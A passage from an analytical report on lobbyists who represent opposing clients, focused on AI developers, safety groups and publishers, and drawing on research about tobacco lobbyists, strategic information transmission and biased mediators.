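That proportion counts people at shared firms, whether or not they personally work for more than one of the companies. If three people at a firm work only for Alphabet and two of their colleagues work only for Nvidia, all five are counted. At most 30 registered lobbyists therefore work for more than one of these six companies, and the true number could be far lower.

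The count is too low in other ways. It leaves out lobbyists who represent both one of the six and a client outside the group, such as a publishers' association or a safety campaign. Those outside clients are the most likely to want the opposite of what a large developer wants. The total of 307 also seems to include in-house lobbyists. If it does, the proportion among contract lobbyists is higher than one in ten.

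The six companies compete for customers, but they often agree about policy. Of the 15 possible pairs, only Anthropic's pairings with Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI are plainly opposed on preemption. Issue One's totals do not show which pairs share a firm, so readers cannot tell from them whether any of the 30 lobbyists worked at a firm with clients on both sides.

The client lists of individual firms suggest that some firms take on clients with compatible interests. Bloomberg Government found that all four of Jeffries Strategies' registered clients in 2025 (Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber) had an interest in AI. Google, Amazon and Meta are commercial rivals, but all three want federal preemption. Goodlatte Group, another small firm, represents Walt Disney, which owns copyrights, and the Association of American Publishers, which represents copyright owners, on AI. Lobbying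 for both Google and the publishers would create an obvious conflict, and neither firm does so. Two examples cannot establish how common this is, but a small firm has good reason to avoid clients with opposing interests.

Frazee's firm, TwinLogic, represents both X Corp., which Elon Musk controls, and Tools for Humanity, a cryptocurrency company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. Musk and Altman have fought each other in court, but that makes the two companies adverse clients only if they also want different things from Congress.

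Some clients share a firm because they are allies. In Tennessee, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which both campaign for AI safety laws, appeared to use the same law firm to lobby, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. Counting every shared firm as a possible conflict would include allies like these.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as allies and opponents

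OpenAI and Anthropic are fierce competitors, but one lobbyist might still be able to serve both, depending on the assignment.

In the summer of 2026, while the Trump administration was preparing a framework for reviewing frontier models, OpenAI and Anthropic quietly lobbied on a shared agenda, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*. They wanted the reviews to cover the models of lagging competitors, such as Meta and SpaceXAI, and they warned officials about Chinese open-source models. Some of those competitors preferred that the government concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that the most capable models most needed review.

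A firm that lobbied for both OpenAI and Anthropic on that framework would have had two clients asking for the same thing, while one that lobbied for OpenAI and one of the dissenting competitors would have had a conflict. On preemption, OpenAI and Meta are on the same side and Anthropic is not, so a firm could easily have a conflict if it represented OpenAI and Anthropic, but not if it represented OpenAI and Meta.

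OpenAI and Anthropic also warned about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. This put them at odds with researchers and startups that depend on such models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, argued that rules of this kind could protect the largest companies from competition.

In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing different versions of a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic had endorsed a version that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the results, and let the state attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. On 21 July OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. A Boston lobbyist working for both companies would have had to argue both for and against the attorney general's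 power to sue.

OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that hired lobbyists in 2025, so in a sense they already share lobbyists on data centers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the two companies and Google exchange information about Chinese companies that copy their models. But OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing efforts in the 2026 midterm elections, in what Quartz (2026) calls the AI industry's first real spending war in Washington.

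### A test for real adversity

Two clients of one firm are fully adverse only if they lobby on the same bill in the same period and ask for opposite things. Each condition rules out a different kind of false positive and is harder to check than it seems.

Matching clients by bill number can pair clients who don't disagree. The annual defence bill of 2025, for example, drew separate AI disputes over limits on selling advanced chips to China and over preemption. Nvidia might have reported lobbying on the bill because of the chip limits, and a group of state officials because of preemption, without the two being opposed. Identifying rivals therefore requires comparing the provisions they lobbied on. Matching by bill number can also miss rivals, as in Massachusetts, where the disagreement was between two versions of a proposal.

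Two clients can be rivals one year and allies the next. In 2025 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, promoted rival ballot initiatives in California. In 2026 they backed a joint bill on age checks and other safeguards for minors, according to Gizmodo. A firm that served both might have had opposing clients in 2025 but would have had allied ones in 2026. Federal lobbying reports are quarterly, so they can also make clients appear to overlap when they didn't. If one client leaves in April and its opponent arrives in June, both appear in the same quarter's filings although the firm never served them at the same time.

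Evidence for the last condition, opposite requests, has to come from outside the filings, but it is sometimes plentiful. According to Encode AI (2026), OpenAI worked to weaken California's AI safety law, a similar law in New York, and an earlier, stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Encode AI's account is not impartial, because it is a party to this dispute and OpenAI subpoenaed its general counsel over his work on the California law. But a firm that lobbied for both OpenAI and Encode AI on any of these measures would have met the condition.

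The test identifies pairs of clients where a lobbyist has a strong reason to hold back in her work for one of them. It does not show whether she actually does, so even a pair that passes the test may come to no harm.

### Three cases involving safety groups

DLA Piper is the best-documented case of a firm with clients on both sides of the argument over AI safety. It lobbied for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, from late 2020 until the second quarter of 2023. By spring 2023 it was also advising OpenAI. The two clients were publicly at odds. In March 2023 the institute had published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

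Lobbying registrations do not show the overlap because they omit DLA Piper's earlier advice to OpenAI. The firm began federal lobbying for OpenAI only in October 2023, according to Bloomberg Law, and the registrations show that the other client had left by then.

The bills do not overlap either. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, which draws on the filings, lists two lobbyists, Tony Samp and Steven Phillips, and four bills. One concerned deceptive AI content in elections, and another would have given researchers access to computing power. Members of Congress introduced all four after June 2023, when the firm had already stopped lobbying for the institute. It is unclear whether DLA Piper ever lobbied for a moratorium or advised OpenAI on how to respond to calls for one. The firm served two clients with opposed public positions at the same time, but nobody has shown that it put both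 positions to an official.

Holland & Knight more openly serves both a technology company and a critic of the industry. Bloomberg Government named both Waymo, the self-driving car company, and the Center for Humane Technology as part of the firm's AI business in 2025. The Center is a non-profit that criticises technology companies for designing products that harm their users. Paul Stimers, a partner at the firm, said he had represented the Center at an AI discussion that Schumer and Senator Todd Young convened and that Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended.

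Waymo and the Center have different concerns, and there is no public sign that they have asked for opposite changes to the same bill. They could do so if, for example, Congress took up a general bill on liability for AI products. The Center might want it to cover every product, while Waymo might want vehicles left out. Waymo also belongs to Alphabet, whose other products include YouTube and AI chatbots, and Public Citizen's researchers counted Waymo's lobbying as Google's. If Waymo is counted that way, Holland & Knight was already working for one of the companies the Center exists to criticise, and not just for a maker of robotaxis.

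The evidence is weakest for an overlap between OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. The law firm Akin Gump lobbied for OpenAI. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) took effect on 21 November 2023 and named four lobbyists, including Reginald Babin, who had been Schumer's chief counsel. ProPublica's *Lobbying Arrangements*, which covers registrations on consumer issues, lists the Action Fund as lobbying through its own staff. The fund may have hired an outside firm to lobby on other issues, but these filings do not show that it shared one with OpenAI.

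The Action Fund was a sponsor of the California safety bill that OpenAI lobbied against and the governor vetoed in 2024. But Altman had signed the parent organisation's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A firm that represented both the Action Fund and OpenAI in Washington in 2024 would have had clients that opposed each other in Sacramento but might have agreed on much in Congress.

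Public evidence doesn't show that any of the three cases meets all the conditions of the test. These cases may not be representative of lobbying in general, because DLA Piper, Holland & Knight and Akin Gump are all law firms, and Rule 1.7(a) normally stops law firms in Washington from arguing both sides of a bill. Directly adverse clients would be easier to find at lobbying firms without a law practice.

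State records offer a better chance of finding firms that lobby for opposing clients, because some states, including Massachusetts, list clients' positions. A researcher could match each lobbying firm with its clients, as the F Minus database does for fossil-fuel lobbyists, and check whether any firm registered support for a 2026 frontier safety proposal on behalf of one client and opposition to it on behalf of another.

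## Why clients hire lobbyists who also work for their opponents

The main explanation in political science for hiring an opponent's lobbyist is that well-connected lobbyists are scarce, so a client who wants one usually has to share. *Why hospitals hire tobacco lobbyists* (Strickland and Chakravadhanula, 2024) describes this as a trade in which clients give up some agency, meaning control over how their lobbyist represents them, for access, meaning time with lawmakers.

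An in-house lobbyist works only for her employer and may believe in its mission, but she may know few legislators. A contract lobbyist who used to work for a committee chair can get a meeting quickly, but she sells the same service to many clients, and only a service contract binds her to any of them (Groll and McKinley, 2015). She might favour a client that pays more. A client could also be embarrassed if a journalist noticed who else she represents.

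Some clients accept these risks with little worry. Strickland and Chakravadhanula cite a director at a large health insurer who was asked in 1993 about sharing a lobbyist with the tobacco industry. He said the company simply hired the lobbyists it thought most effective with legislators.

### What clients pay for

If this explanation is right, clients should pay for a lobbyist's connections as well as her expertise. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared the two using federal lobbying reports from 1999 to 2008, which named about 37,000 lobbyists. They treated a lobbyist as connected to a legislator if she had donated to the legislator's campaign. This measure misses many close ties. Only 39% of the 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress had donated to the relative.

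Bertrand and colleagues then looked at legislators who changed committees. If a legislator moves from a health committee to a defence committee, a lobbyist who sells expertise in health care should keep working on health care, while one who sells her relationship with the legislator should start working on defence. They counted the topics that were new to both the lobbyist and the legislator after such a move. This overlap was 17% to 77% larger for connected pairs, depending on which other differences the model controlled for. Generalists followed legislators more than specialists did, and the study found no sign that lobbyists followed legislators from the opposing party.

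Fees showed a similar pattern. Clients paid 8% to 10% more for a team that included someone with a relevant connection, and 3% to 5% more for one that included a relevant specialist. The average report was for $63,200, so a connection was worth roughly $5,000 to $6,300 per report, or more than $116,000 a year for a lobbyist with a typical workload. Several lobbyists usually share a report, so it is hard to tell how much of the fee each one earned.

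*Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) reviews a sharper test by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, who studied Senate aides turned lobbyists. When the senator an aide had worked for left office, the aide's lobbying revenue fell by 24% and stayed down. The aide presumably knew as much about policy as before, so the drop seems to come from losing the relationship with the senator.

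That reading assumes senators leave office for reasons unrelated to their former aides' business. Bombardini and Trebbi call this a strong assumption, because a senator may retire when their party's prospects are worsening, which could also drive away the aide's clients. The losses were concentrated among lobbyists with ties to powerful committees, and the drop for former House aides was not statistically significant.

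The value of a lobbyist's connections may depend on the political system. Bombardini and Trebbi report that in Canada only 6% of lobbyists followed ministers who moved to new cabinet posts. They suggest that parties matter more in a parliamentary system and individual ministers less. A client in Ottawa may therefore have less reason than one in Washington to accept a lobbyist who also works for its opponents.

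A lobbyist's connection to a particular legislator is hard for others to copy, but the lobbyist can sell it to many clients. If one committee chair will decide what happens to a bill on AI and copyright, developers and publishers both want to reach that chair, and both may try to hire the same former aide. She is also useful to the chair because she can screen requests for meetings.

Between 1999 and 2008, the share of federal lobbyists who worked in-house fell from nearly 60% to less than 40%, according to Bombardini and Trebbi. Total spending on lobbying rose by about 30%, almost entirely because spending on outside lobbyists doubled. *K Street on main* (Strickland and Crosson, 2022) links the growth of multi-client lobbying in the states to lower turnover among legislators, which gives lobbyists time to build lasting relationships with them.

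Some clients may want allies as well as access, and they could see a lobbyist's other clients as an advantage. *Cannabis industry lobbying in the Colorado state legislature*, which covers 2010 to 2021, describes lobbyists who worked for both cannabis businesses and tobacco, alcohol and pharmaceutical clients. It suggests that sharing lobbyists may have helped these industries form alliances.

### Counting health groups with tobacco lobbyists

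Tobacco and health make a good test of the theory because a health group has several reasons to avoid a tobacco lobbyist. Tobacco companies pay well, so the lobbyist might put their interests ahead of a hospital's. Sharing a lobbyist with a tobacco company could also embarrass the hospital, and the two clients may want opposite things from the legislature, for example when a tobacco tax would fund medical programmes.

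The earliest national count that Strickland and Chakravadhanula discuss comes from a 1996 study by Goldstein and Bearman, which used state lobbying records from 1994. Of 450 tobacco lobbyists, all of whom had more than one client, 220 also represented a health organisation, and 303 health organisations had hired at least one of the 450. Goldstein and Bearman broke the health organisations down by type but did not try to explain why some hired tobacco lobbyists more than others.

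Strickland and Chakravadhanula collected state registers from about 1973, 1989 and 2009 and set their totals beside the 1994 count:

| Year | Registered health groups | Groups with a tobacco lobbyist | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1973 | 833 | 17 | 2.0% |
| About 1989 | 3,092 | 269 | 8.7% |
| 1994 | 4,811 | 303 | 6.3% |
| About 2009 | 6,700 | 850 | 12.7% |

The share may look lower in 1994 only because that year's figures come from other researchers, who could have counted health groups differently. The long-run rise is clear either way, but it was uneven across states. By 2009 the share ranged from zero in three states to 35% in Mississippi.

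These figures show who hired whom, but not what the lobbyists asked for. Strickland and Chakravadhanula therefore call the overlaps "ostensible" conflicts. A hospital that wants higher payments for treating poor patients may have no dispute with a tobacco company that year. Many of these 850 groups might not count as adverse clients under the stricter test, which requires opposite requests on the same bill.

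### Which groups accept the risk

To explain the differences, Strickland and Chakravadhanula sorted health groups by who supports them. Institutions, such as hospitals, insurers and drug companies, have no individual members, and this category also includes associations of institutions. Professional groups, such as nurses' associations and unions, have members who join partly to help their careers. Cause-based groups, such as the American Cancer Society, depend on people who join or donate because they believe in the cause, and those people can easily leave if the group embarrasses them. The researchers expected institutions to hire the most tobacco lobbyists and cause-based groups the fewest.

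They tested this on 9,698 observations, each a health group registered in one state in 1989 or 2009. The outcome was the number of tobacco lobbyists the group hired, which was zero in 88.5% of cases and reached 23 in one. They used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely. Two of their four models also accounted for states that had no tobacco lobbyists to hire.

All four models controlled for how many multi-client lobbyists each group hired. Without this control, hospitals might appear to tolerate conflicts only because they hire more contract lobbyists. As a further check, two of the models included only the 7,530 groups that had hired at least one multi-client lobbyist.

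Cause-based groups hired about 40% to 47% fewer tobacco lobbyists than institutions did. Professional groups hired about 18% fewer in the two models restricted to groups with multi-client lobbyists, but there was no clear difference in the other two models.

Even groups with an obvious reason to object sometimes hired tobacco lobbyists. Two state chapters of the American Cancer Society did so, as did the Arizona chapter of the Partnership for a Drug-Free America. Some may not have known that their lobbyists had tobacco clients. In 2017 a journalist told the head of the Rainbow Health Initiative, a Minneapolis health group, that its lobbyist also worked for a tobacco company, and she promptly cancelled the contract. The leaders of a hospital association, an obstetrics association and a state licensing board for doctors learned similar things about their own lobbyists and were not much concerned.

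Another possible explanation is that tobacco lobbyists turn down cause-based groups because these groups tend to pay less. Strickland and Chakravadhanula checked this with 2018 data from Kentucky, Maine, Maryland, Mississippi and South Carolina, where lobbyists report exactly what each client pays. The data covered 3,537 groups, including 593 that worked in health. Health institutions paid their lobbyists about $48,700 on average, and cause-based health groups paid about $21,800.

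Controlling for pay made almost no difference. Cause-based health groups still hired about 75% fewer tobacco lobbyists than health institutions. But this estimate depends on very few cases, because only about 2% of the 80 cause-based health groups in the sample, or roughly two groups, had hired any tobacco lobbyist.

The 2018 data also included groups outside health, and comparing them with health groups casts some doubt on the idea that health groups avoid tobacco lobbyists because of a conflict over policy. Hospitals and other health institutions hired tobacco lobbyists about as often as institutions in other fields did. Cause-based health groups avoided them, but not clearly more than cause-based groups in other fields, such as environmental and good-government organisations. This fits the theory about reputation, since tobacco is unpopular with donors of many kinds. It is weaker evidence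 that groups avoid lobbyists who work for their own opponents.

An earlier study by Strickland, *Bifurcated lobbying in America* (2020), suggests another reason for the pattern. It found that the benefits a group seeks from government predict the kind of lobbyist it hires. A company that wants a tax break for itself may need a few meetings with the right people, while a group that wants cleaner air must lobby for years and may prefer its own staff.

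### Crowded legislatures and state laws

The theory also predicts that clients will accept more conflicts where access is harder to get. Strickland and Chakravadhanula measured competition for access as the number of groups with lobbyists divided by the number of legislators. Around 2009, this ratio ranged from 1.2 in New Hampshire, which has 424 legislators, to 23.6 in Florida.

In the two models restricted to groups with multi-client lobbyists, each additional group per legislator was associated with about 10% to 12% more tobacco lobbyists per health group. In the other two models, the estimate was about 8% and less certain. The models compared each state with itself over time, and few legislatures changed size, so the result mostly reflects growth in the number of groups. Other changes over the same period, such as larger state health budgets, could also have led hospitals to hire more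 prominent lobbyists.

The largest estimate was for anti-conflict laws, which require lobbyists to tell clients about conflicts and usually to get written consent. In these models, a coefficient *b* multiplies the expected number of tobacco lobbyists by *e* to the power *b*. The coefficients for anti-conflict laws ranged from −1.280 to −1.494, which imply about 72% to 78% fewer tobacco lobbyists.

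The Minneapolis case shows how a notice requirement could have such an effect. These laws allow a lobbyist to serve both sides but require that the client be told, whereas the Rainbow Health Initiative found out from a journalist. A lobbyist who expects to lose a client because of the notice may also decline the second job.

The laws may not have caused the whole difference. Only four states (New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah) adopted one between 1989 and 2009. Idaho and Washington already had theirs, so they add little to a comparison of each state with itself over time. Those 20 years also included the 1998 settlement between the tobacco industry and most states. If opinion turned against tobacco faster in the four states that passed the laws, health groups there might have dropped their tobacco lobbyists anyway. And because the study counted individual lobbyists, a firm could have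 lowered the count by assigning its hospital and tobacco clients to different lobbyists.

Disclosure laws had the opposite relationship. Strickland and Chakravadhanula scored each state from 0 to 7 based on what lobbyists had to register or report, including their spending and what each client paid them. Each additional requirement was associated with 18% to 20% more tobacco lobbyists per health group.

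If a hospital can see that a tobacco company provides only a small part of a lobbyist's income, it may decide that the risk of sharing the lobbyist is acceptable. But a disclosure requirement that people who lobby state agencies must register would also put more lobbyists and clients on the register, so researchers could find more overlaps even if nobody had changed whom they hired.

It is also unclear whether clients are better off avoiding shared lobbyists. Strickland and Chakravadhanula measured hiring rather than harm, which they know of no reliable way to measure, partly because a lobbyist can present a defeat to the client as a victory. A health charity that drops a lobbyist who also represents tobacco companies gains some control over how it is represented but may lose access to a committee chair, and the study cannot show which matters more.

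### Predictions for AI clients

None of this evidence comes from AI lobbying, so its implications for AI are only predictions. The theory suggests that AI developers will behave like hospitals. Developers have customers and investors, but no members who joined for a cause, so they should be fairly willing to share a lobbyist with a publisher or a safety group if she has the right contacts. Large developers can also use in-house staff to monitor her. A company that sells itself partly on safety, as Anthropic does, may have more to lose from bad publicity, but the study had no separate category for such companies.

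The prediction for trade bodies depends on who their members are. The Recording Industry Association of America represents record companies, so the study's method would group it with hospitals. A union of illustrators would count as a professional group, and the health data suggest it would be only slightly more cautious than a company, if at all. This may underestimate how cautious illustrators would be about AI. Tobacco is a side issue for most nurses, but many illustrators think AI threatens their livelihood and might be furious to learn that their lobbyist also worked for an AI developer.

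If the theory is right, safety groups that depend on donors should be the most reluctant to share lobbyists with developers. They should rely more on their own staff, or on contract lobbyists without developer clients, and have less access as a result. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which has lobbied through its own staff, fits this prediction. The Center for Humane Technology fits less well, since it used Holland & Knight, which also works for Waymo. Individual cases cannot confirm or refute the prediction, though, because it is about how often groups share lobbyists.

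The source of the donations could also matter. A group with thousands of small donors cannot explain its choice of lobbyist to each of them, but a group with one large funder can ask that funder before hiring. But if the funder objects, the group could lose most of its budget.

Some anti-tobacco campaigners want a stricter approach. *Combatting tobacco industry lobbyists in public health* recommends that health and education groups adopt policies against hiring any lobbyist or firm that represents the tobacco industry. A safety group could adopt the same policy towards AI developers, but this would rule out many well-connected firms, because the largest developers each hire several.

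Opposing clients will probably also share lobbyists more often as more of them lobby on AI. The number of clients lobbying on AI in Washington more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, while Congress still has 535 voting members. Bertrand and colleagues found that when lobbying on an issue increased, the premium for specialists did not grow, and more generalists began working on the issue. If AI follows this pattern, more conflicts will arise at general lobbying firms than at firms that specialise in AI.

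The change of party control in Congress may also lead clients to hire lobbyists who work for their opponents. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists with ties to a party earned more when that party was in power. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, so developers, publishers and safety groups will probably all look for lobbyists who know the new committee chairs.

As of 2023, seven states had anti-conflict laws, including Colorado, Texas and Utah. California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, where AI companies have fought over safety bills, did not. If the laws work as Strickland and Chakravadhanula believe, AI developers and their critics should share lobbyists less often in Texas than in California or New York, after allowing for the number of AI clients in each state.

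## How shared intermediaries pass information to lawmakers and between clients

Lawmakers who write AI rules often depend on interested parties for basic facts, such as what a safety test costs. A lobbyist may know the answer, but her client pays her to get a particular result, so the lawmaker has to decide how much to believe. Working for an opposing client as well could make her more or less believable, depending on who pays her, how often she has to come back to the same lawmaker and what she herself wants.

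### Why interested advice is vague

The standard economic model of this problem comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser knows a figure and sends a message about it to a decision-maker, who then makes a choice that affects them both. The adviser faces no direct penalty for lying, and the decision-maker knows that their interests differ. In equilibrium, when neither could do better by changing strategy alone, the adviser reveals only the range in which the figure falls. Under some further assumptions, the decision-maker learns more when their interests are closer. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem about ranges still holds.

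Suppose a testing rule would cost companies between nothing and $100 million, with every figure equally likely. A lawmaker wants to offer a tax credit equal to the true cost. The lobbyist knows the cost and wants a credit $10 million higher. If the lawmaker believed any exact figure she gave, she would inflate it. But he can believe her if she says only whether the cost is above or below $30 million. He then sets the credit at the middle of the range, which is $65 million if she says "above" and $15 million if she says "below". If the true cost is $25 million, she would like a credit of $35 million. That is closer to $15 million than to $65 million, so she has no reason to lie.

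If they disagreed by only $2 million, she could credibly distinguish five ranges. If they disagreed by $25 million or more, he would learn nothing from her. (These figures assume that both of them mind a credit that is too high as much as one that is equally too low.)

### What a lobbyist gains from candour

A simpler case shows why a lobbyist might want a reputation for honesty. Suppose the testing rule is equally likely to be cheap or costly, and the lobbyist's client wants to stop it either way. If she always says "costly", the lawmaker learns nothing and still thinks there is a 50% chance that the rule is costly.

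Now suppose she always reports a costly rule truthfully but admits that a cheap rule is cheap only half the time. Out of 100 such rules, 50 are costly and 50 are cheap. She calls all the costly rules and 25 of the cheap ones "costly". The lawmaker hears "costly" 75 times, and it is true in 50 of those cases, or 67%. When she says "cheap", he can be certain. The table shows the results for other levels of candour, assuming that he passes the rule only when she says it is cheap.

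| How often she admits a rule is cheap | Chance that a rule she calls costly is costly | How often the lawmaker decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 50% |
| Half the time | 67% | 75% |
| 80% of the time | 83% | 90% |
| Always | 100% | 100% |

Candour can also help the client. Suppose half of all proposed rules are costly, and the lawmaker will drop a rule only when he is at least 60% sure that it is costly. A lobbyist who calls every rule costly never persuades him. If the lobbyist instead admits that half of the cheap rules are cheap, two-thirds of the rules he still calls costly really are, which is enough for the lawmaker to drop them. The lobbyist then gets the rule dropped three times out of four.

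This strategy is hard to stick to. When the lobbyist learns that a particular rule is cheap, she can serve her client better that day by calling it costly. The lawmaker knows this, so he will trust her only if something outside the conversation gives her a reason to be honest.

### Repeated dealings and the client who pays most

The prospect of future access could give lobbyists a reason to provide legislators with good information. *Repeated Lobbying by Commercial Lobbyists and Special Interests* (Groll and Ellis, 2016) models legislators who have little time and cannot see how carefully a lobbyist has checked a proposal, so they give future meetings to lobbyists who meet their standards. Contract lobbyists in the model have no stake in the policy itself. Clients pay them, but Groll and Ellis describe them as in effect the legislator's agents, because without access they have nothing to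 sell. One lobbyist told Groll and Ellis in an interview that keeping access required providing useful, good-quality information.

Whether this works depends partly on how a lobbyist's income is divided among her clients. Suppose she earns $1 million a year, and a client will leave unless she misleads a committee. There is a 20% chance that the committee finds out, in which case she loses all her business. Lying therefore costs her $200,000 on average, so she earns more by being honest if the client pays her $100,000 a year, but more by lying if it pays $700,000. In this simple case, she earns more by being honest only when the client's share of her income is smaller than the chance of being caught.

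Many firms may be too small to pass that test. Groll and Ellis report that the average federal lobbying firm had about nine clients in 2012 and 2013, but the median firm had only four. If four clients pay equally, each provides 25% of the firm's income, and a large AI developer could easily provide more.

A lobbyist with clients on opposite sides might be more likely to be caught misleading lawmakers. If she tells a committee that audits would ruin a developer, and she also works for a safety group with its own engineers, the group may hear of the claim and object. She also has less to gain from any one client's victory. But the lawmaker could get the same check by listening to two separate lobbyists. Groll and Ellis cite work by Dewatripont and Tirole which found that a decision-maker learns most from several advocates, each rewarded by their own client for winning. By relying on a shared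 lobbyist, the lawmaker saves a meeting but may lose the benefit of hearing two people attack each other's evidence.

In Groll and Ellis's model, legislators want both campaign contributions and reliable advice, and will accept less of one in exchange for more of the other. A lobbyist who raises a lot of money can therefore keep her access to them even if her advice is less reliable.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, describe lobbyists as giving selected legislators policy information, political intelligence and labour, much as a matching grant adds to what the recipient already spends. They doubt that persuasion is the main purpose of lobbying, and argue that lobbyists mostly help allies, who need less convincing. If this is right, a lobbyist who works for both a developer and a publisher may take the developer's facts to one set of offices and the publisher's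 to another. Lawmakers on each side would then know more about their own case, but not necessarily about the other side's.

### Lobbyists as gatekeepers

Lobbyists can also convey information through their choice of clients. *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers* (Hirsch, Kang and colleagues, 2023) models a politician who is mainly short of time. An interest group wants a favour, and the politician does not know whether granting it would serve her political or ideological interests. She can investigate, but that takes time. The group can approach her directly or pay a lobbyist, who knows the merits of the request and decides whether to take it on. If the lobbyist is known to turn away bad requests, the politician may grant his clients' requests without investigating.

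The more a politician trusts a lobbyist, the more a client with a bad request will pay for his help, and the more tempted he is to accept. Hirsch and colleagues argue that he can resist only if he cares about the outcome, either because he shares the politician's ideology or because he is personally loyal to her. A lobbyist who cares only about profit screens requests no better than the client would by itself.

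When the politician fully trusts the lobbyist, the lobbyist accepts requests with merit of at least *L* − *π*/*δ*, where *L* is the merit at which he would personally want the favour granted, *π* is the favour's value to the client, and *δ* is how much he cares about policy compared with money. Suppose merit is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the lobbyist and the politician both think only requests of 6 or more should succeed. If *π* is 2 and *δ* is 1, the lobbyist accepts everything from 4 upwards, so two-thirds of the requests he brings are good ones. If he cares twice as much about policy, he accepts only requests above 5, and 80% are good. But a very rich client can lower even a principled lobbyist's standard. If the favour becomes twice as valuable to the client, the minimum falls back to 4.

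This screening is hard to reconcile with client neutrality, because a politician learns nothing when a lobbyist who will serve any lawful client accepts one. The screening also protects the politician's interests, which may differ from the public's. A lobbyist screening for a senator who dislikes all AI regulation would turn away good proposals for safety rules.

Hirsch and colleagues tested the theory on lobbyists for foreign governments, who must report which politicians they contacted and for whom. Their data came from 440 reports by 108 firms between 2007 and 2010 and covered about 13,000 contacts with Congress. They identified 223 individual lobbyists and estimated their ideology from party, campaign donations and service in Congress.

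Lobbyists were more likely to contact politicians who shared their views. A typical increase in ideological distance (one standard deviation) lowered the chance of any contact by about 1.7 percentage points, a large drop given that only 2.3% of all possible lobbyist-politician pairs had any contact. A more unusual prediction was that lobbyists would bring fewer clients to the politicians ideologically closest to them, to protect those relationships. The data supported this, but the effect was small. By a rough calculation from the study's estimates, doubling the ideological distance was associated with 2% to 3% more clients. The pattern reversed for the most distant pairs, nearly all of which crossed party lines.

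The evidence on fees is mixed. Each extra contact was associated with a fee about 0.4% higher, plus another 0.5% if the politician was like-minded. The premium for like-minded contacts was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for features of the lobbying firm. That premium was larger and more robust for autocratic governments, which politicians presumably have more reason to distrust.

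Lobbyists brought fewer clients to the politicians they supported most, which they would have no obvious reason to do if they were simply buying access with donations. The results were also not due to former aides lobbying their old bosses, who accounted for only 14 of the 2,896 pairs in contact.

The results may not apply to AI. These lobbyists contacted Congress for an average of only 1.2 foreign clients a year, so the study provides little evidence about a lobbyist who serves a dozen AI companies. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that large firms may match each politician with a like-minded lobbyist on their staff. If so, two opposing clients could hire the same firm but rely on the credibility of different lobbyists.

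### Why a biased mediator may be more credible

Intermediaries also carry information between opponents. Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a biased intermediary can be easier to believe than a neutral one. He writes about war, but his reasoning applies to other disputes in which each side is unsure how hard the other will fight.

In Kydd's model, one party decides how much to demand, and a mediator has some information about whether the opponent would fight rather than accept. A neutral mediator does not care about the terms and only wants to avoid war. If she thinks the opponent is weak, saying so will encourage a bigger demand and make war more likely. She therefore says the opponent is strong whatever she believes, so the party making the demand ignores her.

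A mediator who favours the listener has a reason to tell the truth. If the opponent were weak, she would want the listener to demand more, so the listener can believe her when she warns that the opponent is strong. The bias has to be moderate, because a fanatical supporter would encourage big demands even when they were reckless. Kydd's example is the Kosovo war of 1999, when the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to accept a deal. Russia was sympathetic to Serbia, so its warnings of a NATO ground invasion were credible. In 1982, Argentina's rulers did not believe the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, who favoured Britain, when he told them that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. These two cases fit the argument but cannot prove it, since the wars differed in many other ways.

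A lobbyist mediating between an AI developer and a safety group could have Haig's problem. If she tells the developer that the group will block the bill unless it includes outside audits, the developer may suspect that she just wants a deal. It might take the same warning more seriously from its own long-standing lobbyist.

Kydd's result is consistent with the gatekeeper theory because in both, people believe someone who shares their interests, whether a politician is listening to a lobbyist or a party to a dispute is listening to a mediator. A neutral adviser who does not care what the listener does can still give honest advice. Kydd's example is a stranger asking the time. A mediator who wants a deal, or earns a bonus for one, is not indifferent to what the parties do.

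Repeated dealings can also make a neutral mediator credible. The mediator in Kydd's model appears only once, while a Washington lobbyist who exaggerates this year will need the same people to believe her next year. A biased mediator should therefore have the greatest advantage when the parties will not meet again and cannot check the claim. A neutral one is more likely to be believed if she depends on her reputation or can show documents.

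Kydd left an exception for future work, a mediator who favours different sides on different issues. Many shared lobbyists are in this position. A lobbyist might side with a developer on preemption and with a publisher on copyright, and each client could have reason to believe her only on the issue where she takes its side.

Even a credible mediator can make conflict more likely. In Kydd's model, under some conditions, a party that would otherwise have made a generous offer asks for more after a trusted mediator says its opponent is weak. In lobbying, a client might strongly object if its own lobbyist told an opposing client that it was weak.

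### Banks' lawyers at the Federal Reserve

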